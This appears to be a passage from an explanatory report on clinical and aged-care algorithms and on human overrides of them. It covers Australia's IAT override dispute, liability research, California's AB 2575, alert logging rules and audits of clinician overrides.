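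The review also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The decision therefore came more than a year before the new arrangement began, when the government's own reviewers had left open whether to remove it. According to Lauren Liao, writing for an aged-care directory, early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override.

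### Complaints about the results

World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), a hostile account of the government's policy, describes *Four Corners*' findings, including the case of Audrey Staniland, a blind 96-year-old with emphysema. Her daughter asked for a reassessment because the price of Staniland's care had gone up, but the algorithm kept Staniland at the level a clinician had given her nearly 12 years earlier. Kathy Eagar, a professor who specialises in healthcare algorithms, told the programme that the IAT considered cognition and frailty too late in the process to affect the result. She also said that a single point at one step could change a person's funding by almost A$40,000 a year.

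In any system with funding levels, somebody will always fall just below a boundary. Overrides are more valuable when the jump in funding at a boundary is large, because a person can lose most of their help through a small error in scoring an answer. An assessor who had just met that person would be well placed to notice the error.

MND Australia's *MND data raises questions over Government claim of fairer aged care assessments* (2026) challenges the fairness argument. The charity, which supports people with motor neurone disease, collected 71 assessments made between November 2025 and April 2026 and found vastly different levels of support for people with the same disease. Some of that variation could be right, since people at different stages need different amounts of help. But the disease progresses quickly, so a level of support that is adequate at assessment may soon be too low.

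Nobody has measured how often the algorithm is wrong. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The case against the IAT is therefore based on individual stories, expert criticism and the lack of a remedy.

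The Ombudsman also said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it, but acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for the compounding factors. Both descriptions can be accurate, since officials could inspect a formula that assessors and families could not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

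### What the government did

The government has added ways to get around the algorithm without giving assessors an override. In June 2026, opposition senator Anne Ruston championed a bill to restore the override (HelloCare, 2026). On 2 July the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a partial concession. An assessment organisation that believed the tool had not captured someone's needs would be able to escalate the case to the "system governor", who is the head of the department (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026). Asked whether families could start this process, Rae said his view was that assessment organisations would do so, in "a very small number of cases" (*Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026).

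The Senate passed the override bill that month, according to Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026). A Senate vote alone does not change the law, and assessors still had no authority to replace results when the Ombudsman reported in October. The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation route, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. In November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

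The department had also let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments, which critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called a workaround. This helps when an assessor has made an entry error, but when the answers are right and the result is wrong, it creates a temptation to change the answers until the algorithm produces a better level. Doing so would leave a false description of the person in the file and hide the assessor's disagreement with the algorithm, which an override would have recorded.

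Rae opposed restoring full discretion, estimating that it could cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* reports this estimate and calls it unsubstantiated. Overrides would cost that much only if assessors raised people's funding very often. That could mean either that assessors are too generous or that the algorithm gives many people too little, so the estimate would be hard to interpret even if it were right. The government could find out which explanation is right by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding, and having independent clinicians review a sample of the cases where assessors disagreed with the algorithm.

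A family can ask for a review within 28 days of the decision, but this is weaker protection than an override. An assessor may know on the day that the result is wrong, whereas a review depends on a frail person or a relative knowing this and having the energy to contest it.

### Pressure from employers

Some American nurses describe a similar lack of power in hospitals where the software does allow an override. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who believed that a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia was wrong. Leukaemia can itself cause the abnormal blood count that triggered the alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval but risked discipline if she was mistaken, so she took the blood sample that the protocol required. She was also a representative of the California Nurses Association,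 which campaigns on the issue.

The nurse's decision to follow the alert made sense for her. If the alert was false, the patient had an unnecessary blood test, with a small risk of infection and a larger bill, but if it was true and she dismissed it, the patient might die and she might lose her job. Personal penalties like this lead nurses to act on weaker evidence, as a lower alert threshold would.

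National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, published a survey of 1,042 registered nurses that year, in which 24% reported that a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the decision, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The last two groups, who could not override the decision on their own, made up about 16% of the whole sample.

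In early 2024 the union surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members. Half said their employer used software to score how much care patients needed, and 69% of those said their assessments differed from the software's. The union opposes much of the AI that hospitals are introducing, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to take part in its surveys. The figures are good evidence that some nurses have faced these restrictions but weak evidence of how common they are. They don't show whether the nurses or the algorithms were right.

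Pressure to follow software is not always harmful. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors after their managers pressed them to resolve red warnings, but Penda had first checked that most of the warnings were good. With Epic's first sepsis model, the same pressure would have pushed nurses to act on alerts that mostly gave them no new information.

### Blame for following and for overriding

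Clinicians also have to think about lawsuits. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A doctor who follows wrong advice can be accused of failing to notice a mistake they should have caught, while one who overrides correct advice leaves a record that they went ahead despite the software's warning.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults, as potential jurors, to read a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

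| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but disagreeing with the software added 14 to 17 percentage points to the share of people who blamed them. Agreeing with it gave little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid losing a lawsuit would therefore follow up almost everything the software flagged, including the many false alarms.

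Information about the software's mistakes can reduce this effect. When the researchers also told participants what share of the software's positive findings were false, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case dropped to about half. A hospital that records its software's false alarms may therefore help its clinicians in court. The drop was much smaller in the lung-cancer case, so a radiologist could not rely on it.

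In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had roughly 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting a recommendation of the standard dose, but rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving the standard dose did not similarly protect them.

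That result is a problem for anyone who relies on overrides to catch strange recommendations. A doctor who refuses an unusual dose is using the override as intended, but the lay participants gave little credit for it. Both experiments are better evidence of what clinicians have reason to fear than of how courts will decide, because participants read a short summary on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and receive instructions from a judge, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

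A hospital that lowers the threshold on its imaging software increases its radiologists' legal risk, because each extra alert they dismiss creates a record that a lawyer could use if the dismissal proves wrong.

### California's fight over AB 2575

California came close to protecting clinicians against both discipline and blame with AB 2575, which Assembly member Ortega introduced in February 2026. The California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation co-sponsored the bill. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, reports Ortega's argument that employers were pressing healthcare workers to defer to AI systems that might be opaque, wrong or biased, and that these workers risked professional and legal blame when they followed bad advice.

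Opponents of the bill included the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association, the state's Chamber of Commerce, and groups representing health plans and life-science companies. Both sides agreed on who should make clinical decisions. According to the analysis, many health professionals, including some who wrote to oppose the bill, argued that AI works best when it supports licensed staff. The two sides disagreed about how much employers should have to disclose, when they could discipline someone, and who should pay for mistakes.

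The bill would have protected doctors as clinicians, but it also covered physicians' own offices, which would have had to provide information about their software and could have faced action by the state medical board if they didn't. That may help explain why the doctors' association sided with the hospitals instead of the nurses.

The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature:

| Issue | Version before the committee in April | Version of 18 June |
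|---|---|---|
| Information about the software | Employers give it to staff and affected patients, with 90 days' notice of new tools | Employers give it to staff who ask |
| Notice that staff may override | Required | Removed |
| Replacing professional judgement | Employers may not use technology to do this | No such ban, only a statement that workers should be free to use their judgement |
| Retaliation | Banned if based on a worker overriding or following the technology | Banned if based "solely" on this |
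| Blaming the clinician for not overriding | Barred as a complete defence | Barred as a complete defence, with other defences expressly kept |

The word "solely" in the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have mattered a great deal in practice. Hospitals legitimately need to discipline a nurse who dismisses alerts without looking at the patient, and the June version allowed this because it kept the worker's duty to provide competent care. But an employer who wanted to punish an override could usually find a second reason, such as late notes or a poor attitude. The worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, but would then have to respond to that second reason.

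The part of AB 2575 about lawsuits concerned superseding causes, which are later events that break the link between a defendant's mistake and the harm. If a vendor's software recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor accepts it and the patient is harmed, the vendor might argue that the doctor's failure to override was a superseding cause, so the vendor owes nothing. The bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from making that argument.

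It would not have made the doctor immune. Defendants could still argue that others shared the fault. If a jury valued the harm at $1 million and put 30% of the fault on the doctor, the vendor could still try to limit what it paid on that basis, but it couldn't use the doctor's failure to override to escape liability altogether. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a vendor that sells its product on the promise that clinicians will check it should not avoid all responsibility when one of them trusts it.

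California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented developers from putting all the blame on the person who failed to stop the AI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. He also vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. However, Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that he signed rules limiting the use of AI to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers. He also signed AB 1979, another health bill from that year. Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), describes the result as leaving professional judgement with clinicians, without the protections for those who disagree with an algorithm.

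The veto of AB 2575 may matter less for lawsuits against vendors than for clinicians who override the software at work. Judges generally treat a later event as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and a busy clinician accepting the software's advice is easy to foresee. A vendor could therefore lose the argument that the clinician's decision was a superseding cause, even without AB 2575. A nurse whose manager objects to an override has less legal protection. General employment law may help if she can show that she was protecting a patient, but she would have to make that case after the hospital had disciplined her.

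## Who reviews alert history, and what do they find?

A clinician may look back at one patient's alerts during a shift, a hospital may audit one alert across thousands of patients, and a developer may use overrides to change what the software recommends. The record of an override can get a clinician into trouble, but it can also reveal a problem with the alert. If a developer misreads the history, the error can affect care for everyone the software covers, rather than the one patient a clinician was reviewing.

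### One patient's past alerts

Suppose the nurse looking after the 71-year-old woman in San Diego answers "no infection suspected" at 10 a.m. That answer silences the alert for eight hours, until 6 p.m., however high the woman's score rises. A new doctor who takes over at 4 p.m. sees no alert and might take that as a good sign. The woman's alert history would show the doctor the morning alert, the nurse's answer and, if the software stored them, the hourly scores since then.

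Past answers to alerts can also mislead. "No infection suspected" looks like a clinical finding, but the nurse may have pressed the button before examining the patient properly. A doctor who treats it as a diagnosis could repeat the nurse's mistake with more confidence.

It is hard to tell how common this use of alert history is, because the hospital audits described below record what clinicians did when an alert appeared, not how often anyone later opened a patient's past alerts. Hospitals could find out, because electronic health records generally log which screens each user opens. Clinicians in the antibiotic study opened the software's explanations only 9% of the time, which suggests that many would not look through a separate list of old alerts without a reason to.

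### What a useful record holds

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant inputs and output, any important departures from the advice, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. This record is meant to let someone later reconstruct what happened, without requiring clinicians to document everything defensively. An audit across many patients needs a few more items than these.

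| Item in the record | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|
| Score | Whether the patient barely crossed the threshold or was far above it |
| Threshold at the time | Whether alerts rose because patients were sicker or because someone changed the setting |
| Model version | Whether accuracy fell after an update |
| Inputs | Whether the model was wrong or had a wrong blood pressure to work with |
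| Viewer | Whether the alert reached anyone who could act on it |
| Response and its time | Whether staff disagreed with the alert or never answered it |
| Reason | Whether the problem was the patient, the timing or a fault in the alert |
| Outcome | Whether the override was right |

Patient outcomes are usually the last data to arrive. *Validation is not enough*, a study of how clinical AI degrades after deployment, notes that hospitals often learn which patients had sepsis only after days or weeks, once staff have coded or reviewed the charts. Until then, a hospital can watch for missing data and for changes in how often alerts fire, how often staff respond, and how quickly they do so. These measures can show that something has changed, but not whether patients are better or worse off.

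A history that contains only alerts has a bigger gap because it omits the patients the tool missed. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, the higher threshold produced 155 alerts, and a log of them would leave out the 40 patients with sepsis who scored below the threshold. To find such patients, the hospital has to keep the scores below the threshold and compare them with later diagnoses.

### Logs under the AI Act

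Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor how it is working. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, unless other laws require something different. Like Article 14, these duties will not apply to AI medical devices until August 2028.

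The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It has no such list for medical software, so a hospital's log may be lawful even if it does not record why a nurse dismissed an alert.

Keeping logs for six months is enough to check most sepsis alerts but too short for breast screening, where a cancer that the software missed may not be found for years. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not then check what score the woman had received. National rules on medical records may require longer storage, though they may not cover a score that never appeared in the patient's chart.

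### HTI-1 and HTI-5

US rules have dealt more with information about the model than with the history of its alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the programme that certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) revised the decision support requirements for certified software.

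Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the main change for predictive tools came in January 2025, when certified software that offered one had to start making 31 "source attributes" available to users, a set of facts often called a model card. They covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients and known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link.

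HTI-1 also required certified software to let users give electronic feedback on alerts built from published evidence. The software had to let hospitals export that feedback along with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This export is close to a basic alert history, but the requirement did not cover predictive models, whose mistakes are often harder to spot from the written logic.

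In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. It would also have removed the model cards and the related risk-management requirements. ONC said the model cards had not proved clinically useful, and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, was much less sweeping overall. It removed 14 criteria instead of 34. But it did remove the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December,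 and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

ONC's argument about usefulness is plausible for bedside clinicians, who rarely have time to read about a model's training data, but weaker for the people who audit alerts. Suppose a hospital finds that staff override a sepsis alert unusually often in pregnant women. A model card could show whether the developer had tested the model on pregnant women or advised against using it for them. Without one, the hospital has to ask the vendor or test the model itself. A large hospital group can demand the information in its contract, but a small rural hospital may have little bargaining power.

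### A few alerts caused half the overrides

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Mayo's software generated about 51 million alert events in hospitals between January and June 2023. Nearly 93% were passive or never displayed, which left about 3.7 million interruptions from around 1,500 different alerts.

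The team excluded alerts about drug interactions and allergies and ranked the rest by how often staff overrode them. It counted an alert as overridden if nobody accepted or acknowledged it, so its figures include alerts that got no response. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all the overrides. Staff overrode these alerts about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others.

More than 30 specialists, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and programmers, then discussed why this was happening. Their explanations for four of the alerts show how little the override rate reveals about the cause:

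| Alert | Times shown | Override rate | What the specialists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified | 303,166 | 99% | It fired if doctors opened the list before pharmacists had done their part |
| Suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | It relied on the patient's general list of diagnoses instead of the reason for admission |
| Emergency department not on treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | It fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record |
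| Early screening for discharge | 120,552 | 86% | The hospital kept it to comply with regulations |

Based on the specialists' explanation, the suicide alert seems to need a better trigger, though a manager who looked only at the third column might switch it off. If even a few of those 141,431 alerts concerned patients at real risk, removing the alert could do serious harm. The hospital may be unable to remove the discharge alert, however little it helps.

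Three of the 11 alerts had become much more frequent during the six months. One of them warned that a patient was not in the right kind of isolation for an infection. The log showed a sharp rise in this alert in April 2023, mostly at one site, and the specialists were unfamiliar with it. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software. The team could not find the cause from the log alone, but interviews with clinical staff pointed to several factors, including the hospital's decision to stop requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19.

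### What clinicians write when they override

Clinicians sometimes explain in the log why they overrode an alert. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found that a logical error made the alert miss some earlier doses of insulin.

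In 2019 Aaron and colleagues used this idea to search a whole system for faults. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the override comments most likely to matter, and the comments revealed malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules. The true share was probably higher, because this method misses broken rules that nobody complains about. The classifier was only moderately accurate, so people still had to read many comments.

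Comments can also show that an alert is medically sound but badly timed. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. It appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. One doctor complained that it prevented them from starting a visit, and another had not met the patient yet.

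The study also shows that an alert's measured effect depends on where the log stops. The alert fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Accepting it placed orders in a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors placed an order for the suggested blood test after 28.2% of alerts but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test order. A log that ended when the order was placed would make the alert's direct effect look three times as large as it was.

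A log of clicks can also make an alert look less useful than it was. In the randomised trial behind this study, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received care in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not. Many doctors seem to have dismissed the alert and followed its advice later, outside the alert window. An audit of overrides alone would have counted those cases as rejections.

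The most common reason for overriding, given in 23% of all alerts, was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". That is sensible after one high reading, but it records only what the doctor intended, so the hospital has to check the chart to see whether anyone repeated the measurement. Charts can also reveal alerts that doctors accepted by mistake. In four cases, a patient told the doctor about a drug that the doctor appeared to have ordered by accident.

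### Language models as readers of comments

Few hospitals have time to read all this feedback. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a single year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu, McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could summarise them. They selected eight alerts with 3,919 comments and asked GPT-4 and two doctors to list the main reasons for overriding each alert. Five decision-support experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

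The experts gave GPT-4's summaries an average of 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the doctors' summaries. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the experts found no invented reasons. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4's summaries were also significantly more useful, but the scores were close (4.0 against 3.9) and the p-value of 0.011 is just above the study's own cut-off of 0.01.

A score of 3.4 means the experts were close to neutral on whether the summaries covered every important topic. If 490 clinicians write "patient declined" and one describes a logical error, even a good summary of the common reasons could leave out the comment the hospital most needs to see. The study measured experts' opinions of the summaries, so it can't show whether using them improves alerts.

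### Vanderbilt's 96 suggestions

Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that, in another project, its researchers used two years of data to train a model that predicts when clinicians will dismiss an alert. They then used explanations of the model's predictions to suggest improvements to the alerts. For example, the model predicted that clinicians would rarely accept a breast-cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care, which implies that the alert should exclude those patients.

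The method produced 1,727 suggestions. Seventy-six matched changes that Vanderbilt staff had later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. The researchers calculated that these 96 changes would have removed roughly 280,000 of the nearly 3 million alerts they analysed, or 9.3%.

The project analyzed past alerts and did not test what happens to patients when the alerts disappear. The 96 suggestions are under 6% of the 1,727 total. The rest were not necessarily wrong, but a hospital that applied all 1,727 automatically would make more than 1,600 changes that neither check had supported. Staff had made 76 of the 96 changes themselves, so the method's main benefit for those may have been finding them sooner.

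Manual review can achieve similar reductions. Liu, McCoy and colleagues report that an earlier Vanderbilt programme, in which staff took each alert through a ten-step review, cut unnecessary alerts by 15%. The process was slow, but it ensured that someone had judged each change clinically. It would be sensible to have the model propose changes and clinicians decide on them.

### Checking what happens after an alert is removed

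Hospitals that remove alerts can at least check whether prescribing changes. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, describe how Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two common warnings. One labelled a drug as "powerful" but didn't require the doctor to do anything. The other appeared when a prescription had seven or more drugs, the number at which a government policy to discourage excessive prescribing reduced the hospital's payment. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

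The hospital also surveyed its doctors and dentists, and 154 of the 615 (25%) responded. Of those who prescribed, 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them, which a log of overrides could not have shown. Many wanted regular opportunities to give feedback, and the researchers call the lack of any such channel a significant design flaw. Because the response rate was low, the most irritated doctors may be over-represented.

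Takizawa and colleagues conclude in their abstract that removing the alerts did not significantly change prescribing, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase. Prescriptions for powerful drugs gradually became less common after the warning about them was removed, so it had apparently not been limiting them. The researchers observed no harm to patients from the change. Still, doctors who found the warning about seven or more drugs annoying may have occasionally responded to it, which their complaints alone would not have revealed.

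### A review of 12 deployments

Audits like these may be unusual. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

The figure of zero reflects only what the studies reported, and researchers often write up a project before routine monitoring has begun or leave the monitoring out. Yesil therefore overstates the finding by concluding that human oversight "vanishes" once software goes live. The summary also doesn't define a "formal mechanism". A strict definition might exclude even the COMPOSER team's fortnightly accuracy checks, if data scientists did them without clinicians.

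*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey with a less extreme result. In 2024, 58.1% of the American hospitals sampled monitored AI after introducing it, though most of those did not continuously check for drift (gradual changes in the data or in performance). Both findings could be true if most hospitals leave monitoring to technical staff. They can see that a model's inputs have changed, but they may not know that nurses are dismissing its alerts because a new ward routine makes the alerts arrive too late.

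*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a British hospital trust reviewed cases in which clinicians and a fracture-detection program disagreed, then used what it learned to write a checklist for introducing AI elsewhere.

### Overrides as lessons for the software

A more ambitious idea is to let the software learn directly from overrides. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that overrides are valuable expert feedback. Developers already train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug and prescribes another makes a similar choice, but with more expertise and with results that the software can track. A team at Altitude developed the proposal while working with clinicians who manage chronic diseases.

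The main difficulty is that clinicians override for very different reasons, and the software should respond to each one differently:

| Why the clinician overrode | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| The software lacked information | The patient has stopped taking a drug, but the chart does not show it | The data the software receives |
| The clinician judged the same facts differently | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The recommendation |
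| There was no time or staff | The doctor will discuss the drug next week | Nothing |
| A local rule took priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The software's information about local rules |
| The clinician lacked skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | The support that the clinician receives |

Clinicians rarely label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns of behaviour. If it infers wrongly, it may stop giving good advice, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a guideline-recommended heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it, while 15 experienced ones accept the recommendation. A system that counted everyone equally would treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it.

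Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are more capable in the relevant area. In the simplest version, a clinician's weight is

β₀ + β₁ × κ

where κ is the clinician's estimated capability, from 0 to 1. The constant β₀ gives everybody some influence, and β₁ controls how much extra the experts get.

Whether this rescues the recommendation depends on the constants. If each expert counts four times as much as each of the others, the 15 experts outvote the 35 by 60 to 35. If each expert counts only twice as much, they lose by 30 to 35, and the software still drops a drug that patients need. (This treats learning as a weighted vote, which is simpler than the full method.)

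Estimating clinicians' capability is harder still. The system rates clinicians partly by how well their decisions match its current model's predictions, and uses those ratings to update the model. A doctor who is the first to notice a fault in the software could therefore look incompetent and lose influence. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose testing the updated model against patients' outcomes. The developer would need careful statistical methods to separate the effect of an override from the effect of the patient's illness, because a patient who goes into hospital after a doctor refuses to prescribe the drug might have been admitted anyway.

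The scores could also affect how clinicians behave. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more detailed version could help supervisors interpret clinicians' performance. A nurse who already risks discipline for overriding an alert might override alerts even less often if each disagreement could lower a capability score. The software would then learn from answers that its own scoring had distorted.

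Agreement is also an unreliable guide. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking gives the software almost no information, but a simple system would treat every acceptance as an endorsement. Experienced clinicians may also share a bad habit, and giving their responses more weight would reinforce it.

### Alerts that can no longer be corrected

The most serious risk is that the software wrongly stops making a recommendation and then gets no feedback to correct the mistake, because clinicians cannot accept or override advice they never see. Meanwhile, the override rate falls and the remaining advice looks better. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem and acknowledge that their method does not prevent it automatically.

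For example, suppose staff dismiss sepsis alerts for 95% of patients in each of two groups of 1,000. Ten patients in the first group have sepsis, and 100 in the second do. Staff accept only 50 alerts in the second group, so they wrongly dismiss alerts for at least 50 patients with sepsis. A system that learned only from dismissals would treat the groups alike and might silence the alert for both.

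Under the earlier cost rule, with its cut-off of 6.6%, the hospital should instead silence the alert for the first group, where the chance of sepsis is 1%, and keep it for the second, where it is 10%. Reviewers need data on outcomes as well as overrides to tell the two groups apart. The outcome data may also be incomplete, because a patient whose alert staff dismissed may never have the tests that would have confirmed sepsis.

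Singh and colleagues recommend checking the advice a system has stopped giving by comparing it with guidelines and occasionally bringing it back for testing. They say work to validate parts of their framework is under way. For a sepsis model, a hospital could keep calculating scores silently for patients whose alerts it had switched off, much as Penda did for its comparison group in Nairobi. Clinicians could then review a sample of those patients' charts every few months and count how many had developed sepsis without a warning.
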